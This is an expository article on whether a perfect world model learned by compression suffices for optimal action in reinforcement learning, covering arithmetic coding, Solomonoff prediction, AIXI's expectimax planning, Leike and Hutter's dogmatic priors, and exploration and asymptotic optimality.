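# Is a perfect world model, learned by compression, enough to find the best action in reinforcement learning?

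## World models, compression and the best action

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that act in an environment and receive rewards. Many of these agents use a world model, which gives the probability of each possible response from the environment, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. Compression is relevant because a predictor that gives high probability to data can also be used to store the data in few bits, and the reverse also holds. Some researchers conclude that an agent that compresses its experience well enough will predict its environment perfectly, and that choosing the best action is then a solved problem of decision theory. The best-known proponent of this position is Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, whose theory of ideal agents also supplies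 much of the vocabulary for discussing it.

### Agent, environment and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_t$. The actions and percepts before step $t$ make up the history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Rewards can be very sparse. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move.

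The next percept may depend on everything that came before, so Hutter treats the complete history as the state of the world. No state then occurs twice in an agent's lifetime, so the agent cannot rely on what happened the last time it was in the same state. It has to find regularities that carry over from one history to another, and compressors work by finding regularities.

Value is the expected discounted sum of future rewards under a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$:

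$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}, \pi, \mu\Big]$$

The weight $\gamma_k$ sets how much a reward at step $k$ counts. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the weights must have a finite sum, which keeps value finite even for an agent that never stops. Data can't determine what the weights should be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the trade-off between early and late reward has no unique optimal solution in a task without a fixed end, so someone has to choose a discounting scheme. Once the weights are chosen, the best policy is the one with the highest value.

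In some problems, a good forecast is nearly enough to choose the best action. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. If $p$ is the probability of rain, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.2p$ for the umbrella and $p$ for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when $p$ is above 0.125. Since taking an umbrella doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, minimising today's expected loss is also part of the best plan for the year. In chess, each move changes which positions can arise later. Hutter notes that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, even with a finer reward that counted the pieces on the board.

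A world model, like the environment itself, is a function that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible percept. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) therefore uses a single definition for the true environment and the agent's subjective model of it. Each percept contains an observation and a reward, so the model has to predict both. The action is an input, so the model also has to give some prediction for actions the agent has never tried.

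Engineers use the term "world model" more loosely. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats world models as compact descriptions of how an environment can change, which a planner or controller can query. One of its guiding questions is how such a model can improve action rather than merely fit observations. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the core objective of a world model is explicitly to compress observations and actions jointly, as far as possible.

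### Why compression and prediction are the same task

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first symbol, divides that among the possible second symbols, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string "AIXI". The model in the example assigns A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The model then assigns I a probability of 0.6 after A, and the interval shrinks to 0.09 to 0.36, whose width is $0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.27$. After the last symbol, the width equals $P$, the probability of the whole string under the model. Specifying a number inside this interval takes about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, and rounding adds less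 than two bits however long the string is. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover every symbol.

The length of the code is therefore a sum over symbols, $\sum_i \log_2 \big(1/p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)$. A symbol takes few bits if the model gave it a high probability and many if it gave it a low one. Developers train language models to minimise this same quantity, which they call log loss. A compressor can also be converted into a predictive model. If it needs three more bits when a certain symbol comes next, that can be read as a probability of $2^{-3}$, or one eighth, for the symbol. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, with arithmetic coding to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%, respectively.

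Those percentages leave out one cost. The decoder needs the model, so an honest count adds the model's own length:

$$\text{total length} = \log_2\frac{1}{P(X\mid M)} + L(M)$$

where $X$ is the data and $M$ the model. The second term can dominate. The language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size in Delétang and colleagues' test, and to 1,408.9% once they added the parameters. The term has a purpose, though. Without it the best model would be one that stores the data verbatim and gives it probability 1, and such a model has found no regularity and predicts nothing new. A developer can avoid most of the cost by training the network during compression, one piece of data at a time. The decoder can then repeat the training, and needs only the short learning program instead of billions of finished weights.

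Hutter's standard illustration is the number π. It appears in the FAQ of the Hutter Prize, a compression contest that he funds, under the title *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. To someone who sees no pattern in the first thousand digits after the decimal point, each digit has probability one tenth, and encoding the sequence takes $1000 \times \log_2 10$, or about 3,322 bits. Each digit does turn up about a tenth of the time, but this person can still only guess the next one. Someone who recognises π can write a short program that prints the digits. Under that model the data have probability 1 and need no bits beyond the program itself. For a million digits, the patternless model needs about 3.3 million bits, whereas the program is hardly longer than before. The person with the program can also predict digit 1,001, because recognising π makes both the shorter code and the prediction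 possible.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every predictor that a computer can run. His mixture, now called the universal prior, gives a predictor $q$ with a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. It therefore assigns any data at least $2^{-\ell(q)}$ times the probability that $q$ assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's code is at most $\ell(q)$ bits longer than the code based on $q$, however much data there is. The mixture thus compresses almost as well as the best predictor in it, without anyone having to know in advance which one that is. No computer can evaluate the mixture exactly, and practical compressors approximate it.

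### The claim

The Hutter Prize offers a nominal €500,000 for progress in compressing enwik9, a file containing the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total size, including the decompressor, to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. On the contest's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter explains that the contest uses file sizes because they "are hard numbers", while intelligence is a slippery concept.

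The Hutter Prize FAQ argues from compression to good action in three steps: better compression gives better prediction, good prediction of the environment is "key for being able to act well", and sequential decision theory "tells you how to exploit such models" for optimal rational actions. The first step is close to a theorem, for the reasons above. The second makes prediction important but not sufficient, and the third adds a theory that is not part of compression. Hutter acknowledges this in the same FAQ, which names compression and utility maximisation as the two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, from which everything else is supposed to emerge.

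Others have read the prize as making a stronger claim. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which approximates an ideal compressor with a neural network, starts from the premise that the ability to compress information is equivalent to intelligence. Hutter's own teaching is more cautious. His course slides list data compression as one of several approaches to general intelligence, alongside logic, economics, control theory and machine learning, with the comment "Separately too limited for AGI, but jointly very powerful". *hutter prize*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, calls the theory behind the contest impeccable but criticizes its rules, which require a small fixed file and limited hardware, while the best predictors now come from enormous training runs. If this criticism is right, the prize is a poor benchmark, but that does not weaken the step from prediction to action.

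Hutter's later statements keep the same two-part structure. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names universal learning and stochastic planning as the two key elements of his ideal agent. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) approximates them with two unrelated algorithms, context tree weighting for learning and Monte Carlo tree search for planning. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, suggested that large-scale pretraining approximates universal compression, and that the recipe for a general agent would add explicit planning and decision-making, including search at the time of use. They also cite work on moving most of the burden into the predictor, and they leave open how far today's models already learn to plan without a separate planner. The dispute worth having is therefore about how much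 of the difficulty lies in planning, since "tells you how to exploit such models" could describe a routine calculation or most of the problem.

### The formula for the best action

The calculation that decision theory prescribes has the name expectimax. For an agent at step $t$ that counts rewards up to step $m$, the best action is

$$a_t^{*}=\underbrace{\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}}_{\text{planning}}\;\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Big]\;\underbrace{\prod_{j=t}^{m}\mu(e_j\mid h_{<j}\,a_j)}_{\text{learned}}$$

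The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The product is the world model, the only factor that is learned. It gives the probability of a particular sequence of future percepts if the agent takes a particular sequence of actions. The bracket holds the discounted reward along that sequence. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the action with the best average. *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) labels the product "Learning" and the part before it "Planning". The weights $\gamma_k$ and the last step $m$ belong to neither. They specify what the agent is for, and its designer has to set them.

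The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses $a_{t+1}$ after it has seen $e_t$. The second maximum is therefore inside the first sum and can give a different action for each percept. If all the maxima were moved to the front, the formula would return the best sequence of actions fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent later observes. Evaluating the correct version directly requires searching a tree that branches at every action and every percept, so the work grows exponentially with the number of steps.

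The formula assumes that the agent knows $\mu$, the true environment. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, does not know it and puts a mixture in its place. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) contains a compact definition. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of possible environments $\nu$, each with a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

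where the double bar separates the percepts from the actions on which they depend. AIXI is the policy of highest value in $\xi$ when the class contains every computable environment and the weights follow the universal prior. Under the simplest version, in which every environment is a deterministic program, learning is a process of elimination: programs that would have produced a different history drop out, and among the survivors a program one bit shorter counts double. AIXI then runs expectimax over what is left.

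As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is also incomputable, and according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a badly chosen universal prior can keep it from ever converging to the best actions. Even in AIXI's definition, compression replaces one factor of the formula and leaves the maxima and sums unchanged.

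### Two doors and one model

A small example shows what the planning operations contribute even when the world model is perfect. An agent can choose once between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, starting immediately. The right door gives 0 at the first step and 1 at every step after that. The agent's world model predicts both reward sequences with probability 1. With no discounting, the totals are as follows.

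| Steps that count | Left door | Right door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | right |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | right |

Over $m$ steps, the left door gives a total reward of $0.5m$ and the right door $m-1$. If the agent goes on forever and each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, the left door is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ and the right door $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the right door is better exactly when $\gamma$ is greater than one half. The model and its code length are the same in every row of the table. The model gives probability 1 to everything that happens, so the data add no bits and the total is the length of two short rules. The agent could not find out which row applies by compressing further.

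In this example, "horizon" can mean the number of steps over which rewards count, which is part of the agent's goal, or the number of steps a planner looks ahead, which is a limit on its computation. If rewards count over three steps but the planner looks only one step ahead, it picks the left door and collects 1.5 instead of the available 2, entirely because its search is too short.

Aslanides and Everitt demonstrate a related failure with an agent that is still learning. The agent moves through a maze where it loses 1 point of reward for each move and 5 for bumping into a wall, and where hidden dispensers give 100 points at random, some more often than others. It explores efficiently and learns quickly, but it settles for a locally optimal policy because further exploration does not appear worthwhile within its short planning horizon. The short horizon also limits what the model will ever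 learn, since the agent stops collecting the data that would correct it.

### Three senses of "perfect"

Whether a perfect world model is enough depends on what "perfect" means, and the word has at least three senses in this debate.

A world model can predict the agent's own history perfectly, which is the sense of "perfect" most closely tied to compression of experience, and still not be enough to find the best action. Suppose the agent went through the left door and has received a reward of 0.5 at every step since. The rule "the reward is always 0.5" predicts that history without error and compresses it to almost nothing. The agent has no data from behind the right door, so what the model predicts there makes no difference to the code length. The model might assign the right door a reward of 0 or 100, and if the agent ever faces the same doors again, it may choose badly even though the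 model fits all its past experience.

A stronger requirement is that the model be right about every possible action sequence, including those the agent has never begun. Every probability in the expectimax formula is then correct, so the formula gives the best action for whatever discount weights the designer has chosen. Such a model is enough in principle, but the agent's own history may not contain the data needed to learn it.

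The most demanding sense adds that the model can be searched quickly. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game and fit on a page. Hutter observes that optimal chess becomes trivial with unlimited computational resources, and the observation depends on that condition. Even the two-door example becomes laborious to search if another pair of doors stands behind each door. After thirty pairs there are more than a billion routes, and a short, correct description of them all need not indicate which is best. Choosing an action would be the routine step it is claimed to be only if the model were right about every action and could be searched quickly.

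## What an ideal predictor learns from its own history

Solomonoff's mixture has a very strong prediction guarantee when the predictor only observes its data and has no influence on it. When the predictor is also an agent, the guarantee still covers the results of the actions it takes, but in general it doesn't cover the results of actions it never takes.

### Prediction without action

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) calls a problem "passive" when predictions don't affect the future data, as in forecasting the movement of the planets. Suppose the data come from a source $\mu$, which may be a fixed rule or a random process. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. To encode the data, Solomonoff's mixture $M$ needs at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than a code based on the true probabilities, and every prediction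 error counts toward this fixed limit.

The argument is simplest for a deterministic source. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the predictor always guesses the symbol to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. If the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the weight of the correct program, so the predictor makes at most $K(\mu)$ wrong guesses in total. If the shortest program for the digits of π had 1,000 bits, the predictor would get at most 1,000 of the infinitely many digits wrong.

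For random sources, Solomonoff proved a bound on the squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) describes it as the key result that justifies using the mixture for long sequences of low complexity. For a sequence of zeros and ones it reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

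The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite, so the expected error must shrink towards zero. For a source of 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347. The mixture's probability is therefore off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 steps, on average over the data the source might produce.

Even a predictor that uses the true probabilities will make mistakes on random data, and the mixture makes some more. A bound in Leike's thesis limits how many more. If the first predictor is expected to make a million mistakes on data from a 1,000-bit source, the mixture adds at most about 76,000, which is under 8% of that million. If the first predictor is expected to make 100 million, the mixture adds at most about 746,000, which is under 1%.

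Bounds of this kind also apply to one-step decisions. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists several error measures that obey them, including the square of the extra loss from deciding by the predictor's probabilities instead of the true ones. Someone who uses the mixture each morning to choose between an umbrella and sunglasses will therefore, in the long run, do almost as well as someone who knows the true chance of rain. For problems like this, a good enough compressor is sufficient if the agent then picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

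The guarantee limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. Leike notes that the mixture's confidence in the next symbol of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* adds that the bound on total loss holds only in expectation, so the remaining loss is small after most beginnings of a sequence, but not all.

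The length of a program also depends on the language, which in the theory is set by the reference machine, a universal computer. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running an interpreter. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine therefore changes $K(\mu)$ by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for all sources. With an interpreter of 2,000 bits, a limit of 1,000 wrong guesses becomes a limit of at most 3,000. That limit is useless to someone who has only 3,000 symbols to predict, and Leike warns that the interpreter's length can rule out any useful guarantee over a limited time. In the long run, the mixture succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine.

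Leike shows that an ideal compressor, which uses only the shortest program that reproduces the data, has the same kind of guarantees as a predictor that averages over many programs. He connects this result with the Hutter Prize. The theorem does not cover practical compressors such as gzip, because they never pick up some computable patterns.

### What survives when the predictor acts

Let $\pi$ be any policy, and let the true environment $\mu$ be one of those in AIXI's mixture $\xi$. If the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability 1

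$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The value the agent expects from continuing with $\pi$ approaches the actual value of $\pi$. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence and proves it for the mixture and for the ideal compressor. The theorem doesn't require situations to repeat or mistakes to be reversible, so it is much more general than most convergence results in reinforcement learning.

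But the same policy appears in both terms, so the theorem doesn't compare $\pi$ with any alternative. Another policy may have a much higher value than $\pi$ in the true environment even though the agent expects its value to be lower. The agent then has no reason to try the better policy, and unless it does, it gets no data that would correct its mistake.

The reason lies in how data change the weights of competing models. Take two environments, $\nu$ and $\rho$, that give the same percepts with the same probabilities as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and differ only after some other action. By Bayes' rule, their relative weight after a history $h$ produced by $\pi$ is

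$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h)}{w(\rho\mid h)}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\rho)}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\rho(h)}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\rho)}$$

because $\nu(h)$ and $\rho(h)$ are equal. After a million steps, the ratio is what it was at the start. In terms of compression, both models encode the history in the same number of bits, so the total code length favours whichever has the shorter program, regardless of which is true.

Suppose the agent with the two doors now faces them at every step and has always gone left. One model predicts that the right door gives a reward of 1, and a second predicts a reward of 0. If the second model is three bits shorter, the universal prior gives it eight times the weight of the first, and it keeps that advantage as long as the agent goes left.

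Preferring the shorter model is often sensible. Someone who has seen many stones fall can predict that the stone in their hand would fall if released, because a law covering all stones is shorter than a law with an exception for this one. Many useful predictions about untried actions are made this way. But the agent's data do not test these predictions, and they are right only if the true environment is simple in the language of the reference machine. The invariance theorem helps little here, because it still allows the choice of machine to change a model's length by a constant number of bits. That constant makes no difference in the long run when data keep accumulating against the wrong model, but it can permanently reverse the order of two models that fit the data equally well.

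### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has this weakness. They constructed a prior that is universal by the usual definition but makes AIXI follow almost any policy chosen in advance. Rewards in their paper lie between 0 and 1. They divide value by the sum of the remaining discount weights, so it is a weighted average of future rewards and also lies between 0 and 1.

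The construction begins with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a computable policy $\pi$, which may be a foolish one. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with exactly the probabilities of $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first action that $\pi$ would not have taken, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever, an outcome they call hell. This environment belongs to the class that AIXI considers, so a prior may give it a large weight. The new mixture is

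$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment with a positive weight in $\xi$ still has a positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too.

Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ and has seen a history $h$. Since $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu(h)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

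The history has cancelled out. The weight is the same at the first step and after a billion steps, whatever the percepts were.

To choose its next action, the agent compares obeying $\pi$ with deviating from it. The two parts of the mixture agree about the results of obeying, so the value of obeying is at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. If the agent deviates, it gets 0 according to $\nu$ and at most 1 according to $\xi$, since no reward is higher than 1. As long as $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$,

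$$V_{\text{deviate}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon\;<\;V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\;\le\;V_{\text{obey}}$$

The action $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent follow an arbitrary ideology.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the environment with hell has a weight of $1/1.01$, or about 0.9901, and all the other environments share the remaining 0.0099. Suppose $\pi$ always takes the left door, which gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, while the right door would give 1. Even if all the other environments correctly gave 1 for the right door, the agent would expect at most 0.0099 from it. It expects about 0.02 from the left door, so it goes left every time and collects a fiftieth of the available reward. Its predictions about the left door are still as good as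 possible. The theorem would stop applying only if the expected value of going left fell to 0.01 or below.

Watching other agents would not necessarily help. The theorem holds for every history in which the agent itself has followed $\pi$, including those in which its camera shows others going through the right door and doing well. In $\nu$, the reward drops only when this particular agent deviates from $\pi$. Genewein and colleagues, discussing how AI systems could share experience, mention the more general problem that observations of someone else's behaviour can be causally insufficient for learning to make decisions.

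The 2015 proof requires the mixture to be one of the environments considered. In his thesis, Leike removed this requirement by pairing each environment with a twin that behaves identically until the first deviation and then always gives a reward of 0. He shifted almost all of each environment's prior weight to its twin.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at very easy tasks. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than tossing a coin. When AIXI chooses between slot machines with fixed odds, a dogmatic prior can make it play any one machine forever, provided that machine's average payout isn't zero.

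The same prior would do little harm to a predictor that only observes. Leike and Hutter calculate that a program written for the original reference machine needs at most $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ extra bits on the dogmatic one. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is seven bits, which means at most seven additional wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence, by the halving argument above. By contrast, the agent at the two doors loses 98% of the reward at every step.

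Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to an agent that counts rewards only up to some step $m$. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine has to begin with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All combinations of the extra bits have equal weight, so for every environment in which action 0 has the better result, there is an equally probable one in which action 1 does. Every action then has the same expected value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine has to be designed for a particular $m$, and the result no longer holds if rewards count beyond that step.

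### What remains of AIXI's optimality

No invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's behaviour in general. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some reference machine brings AIXI's value within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's value in every environment. The choice of machine can determine almost everything an agent does, although it causes a predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes.

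In 2008, Legg described two results of Hutter's as the strongest known for a completely general agent. One is that AIXI's behaviour converges to the optimum in every setting where a general agent's behaviour can do so. This theorem is useful for some restricted classes of environments. For example, it applies if the mixture contains only environments in which the latest observation fully reveals the state and every state can recur whatever the agent does, provided that the agent's effective horizon for rewards keeps growing. Hell is impossible in such a class. But the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, the class that makes AIXI universal.

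The other result is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments this is true of every policy, including one that never does anything. If a rival supposedly beats a policy, there must be a history after which the two act differently. An environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because its program has to store only a finite history and one action. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

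AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure is the value of a policy from the first step onwards, averaged over environments with the weights of the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

On this definition, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The weights depend on the reference machine, however. Leike and Hutter showed that, for any given version of AIXI, one can choose a machine that gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. Measured with that machine, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. With another choice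 of machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine.

### An agent that stops exploring

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that even a reasonable reference machine would not solve all these problems. Hutter had conjectured that in every computable environment AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value approaches the best possible value on average over time. Tor Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that Orseau refuted the conjecture for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The main idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

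AIXI explores at first. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it doesn't need a separate bonus for novelty, because an action likely to reduce its uncertainty in a useful way has a high expected reward in the long run. Once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment, it stops exploring, because it expects to gain less reward from what it would learn than it would give up.

The doors show roughly why this is a problem. Suppose the right door gives nothing and the agent stops trying it after step 10,000. Another computable environment is identical up to that step, but its right door gives a reward of 1 from step 10,001 onwards. The same agent there would see the same history, make the same choices and never discover the change. Stopping isn't an error of reasoning, because checking the right door forever would lose reward in every environment where it stays empty.

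*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) separates two flaws that are sometimes confused. AIXI in general explores too little to be asymptotically optimal, which is Orseau's result, and a bad prior, such as the dogmatic prior, can make it perform poorly. Orseau's theorem shows that for every fixed prior, the agent falls short in some environment. The dogmatic prior is a special case in which the agent may never explore. Researchers have responded to both flaws with agents that explore more than AIXI.

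### How much the bad priors matter

An obvious objection to the dogmatic and indifference priors is that nobody would use them. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind these priors are unnatural, and they hope such examples will help in the search for a natural one. So far nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they imitate one another. This would have required a stable distribution over machines, and he proved that none exists. Another suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each run the other with a short interpreter, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

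Description length doesn't reliably identify a bad machine either. Describing the dogmatic machine takes roughly as many bits as describing the original machine, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$, and a policy like "always go left" adds very little. The objection is still reasonable as a point about likelihood, because a designer who picks an ordinary programming language has no reason to expect a prior that predicts hell for every deviation. But the objection doesn't show that such a prior will be right about untried actions, and milder biases of the same kind are much harder to notice.

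The other common defence is that AIXI is still the best agent on average under its own prior. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, which increasingly capable systems could approach but never reach because AIXI is incomputable. They use the Legg–Hutter score to explain what it means for one system to be more intelligent than another overall. They also say that a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, but as the tests become broader, AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually.

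The defence is correct, but it holds for every version of AIXI. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is the best agent on average under that prior, yet it goes through the wrong door for ever. Being best on average under a prior is good evidence of good behaviour only if the prior describes the environments the agent will meet well. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in ours.

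They note that theorists often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may cause problems in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This should work well against biases that the data contradict. It helps with biases about the agent's own untried actions only to the extent that the model applies what happened to others to the agent, which depends on the prior.

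### Probability that belongs to no percept

The universal mixture's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so their probability goes to no percept. This missing probability makes little difference to a forecaster, but it can change what an agent does, because an agent that maximises expected value needs a rule for what it is worth.

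The usual rule is to treat the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. Any way of distributing the missing probability among possible futures is then admissible. To get a single number, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that need not add up. In their setting, it equals the lowest ordinary expected value among the admissible distributions, so the agent assumes the worst of them.

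They illustrate the issue with an environment that has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of one half that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action has a value of 1. The value of always taking the risky one depends on the rule:

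| Rule for the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| Rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to 1 | 1 | 2 | risky |

In the first row, the reward at step $t$ is 2, and its weight and probability are both $2^{-t}$, so summing over all steps gives 2/3. In the second row, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because the only possible rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. This adds another 2/3. The third row follows a proposal by Solomonoff, which roughly amounts to ignoring any hypothesis that has stopped making predictions.

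If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, death is equivalent to the worst case, so the first two rules always agree. This is why the standard definition of AIXI's value rarely requires a choice between them. Negative rewards make death attractive under the death rule. Suppose we subtract 3 from every reward in the example, so that the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. Under the death rule, always playing safe is now worth −2 and always taking the risk −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. In an environment that never ended, subtracting 3 from every reward would not change the ranking of policies.

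The agent can't use its history to choose between these rules, because the data are the same under all of them as long as percepts keep arriving. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

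## How much exploration a correct model requires

An agent gets no data about actions it never takes, so its model of them can stay wrong forever. Exploring would correct the model, but the agent loses reward whenever the untried action turns out to be worse. To be guaranteed to eventually act well in every computable environment, an agent must keep exploring forever. It can spend a shrinking share of its time exploring, but in a dangerous environment even that will eventually destroy or incapacitate it.

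### Two standards for acting well in the end

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter defined two standards for an agent that has to learn its environment. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value any policy can achieve in environment $\mu$ after history $h_{<t}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are again divided by the sum of the remaining discount weights. Without this division, every difference in value would shrink to zero simply because late rewards count for little.

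A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average shortfall:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\Big]\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

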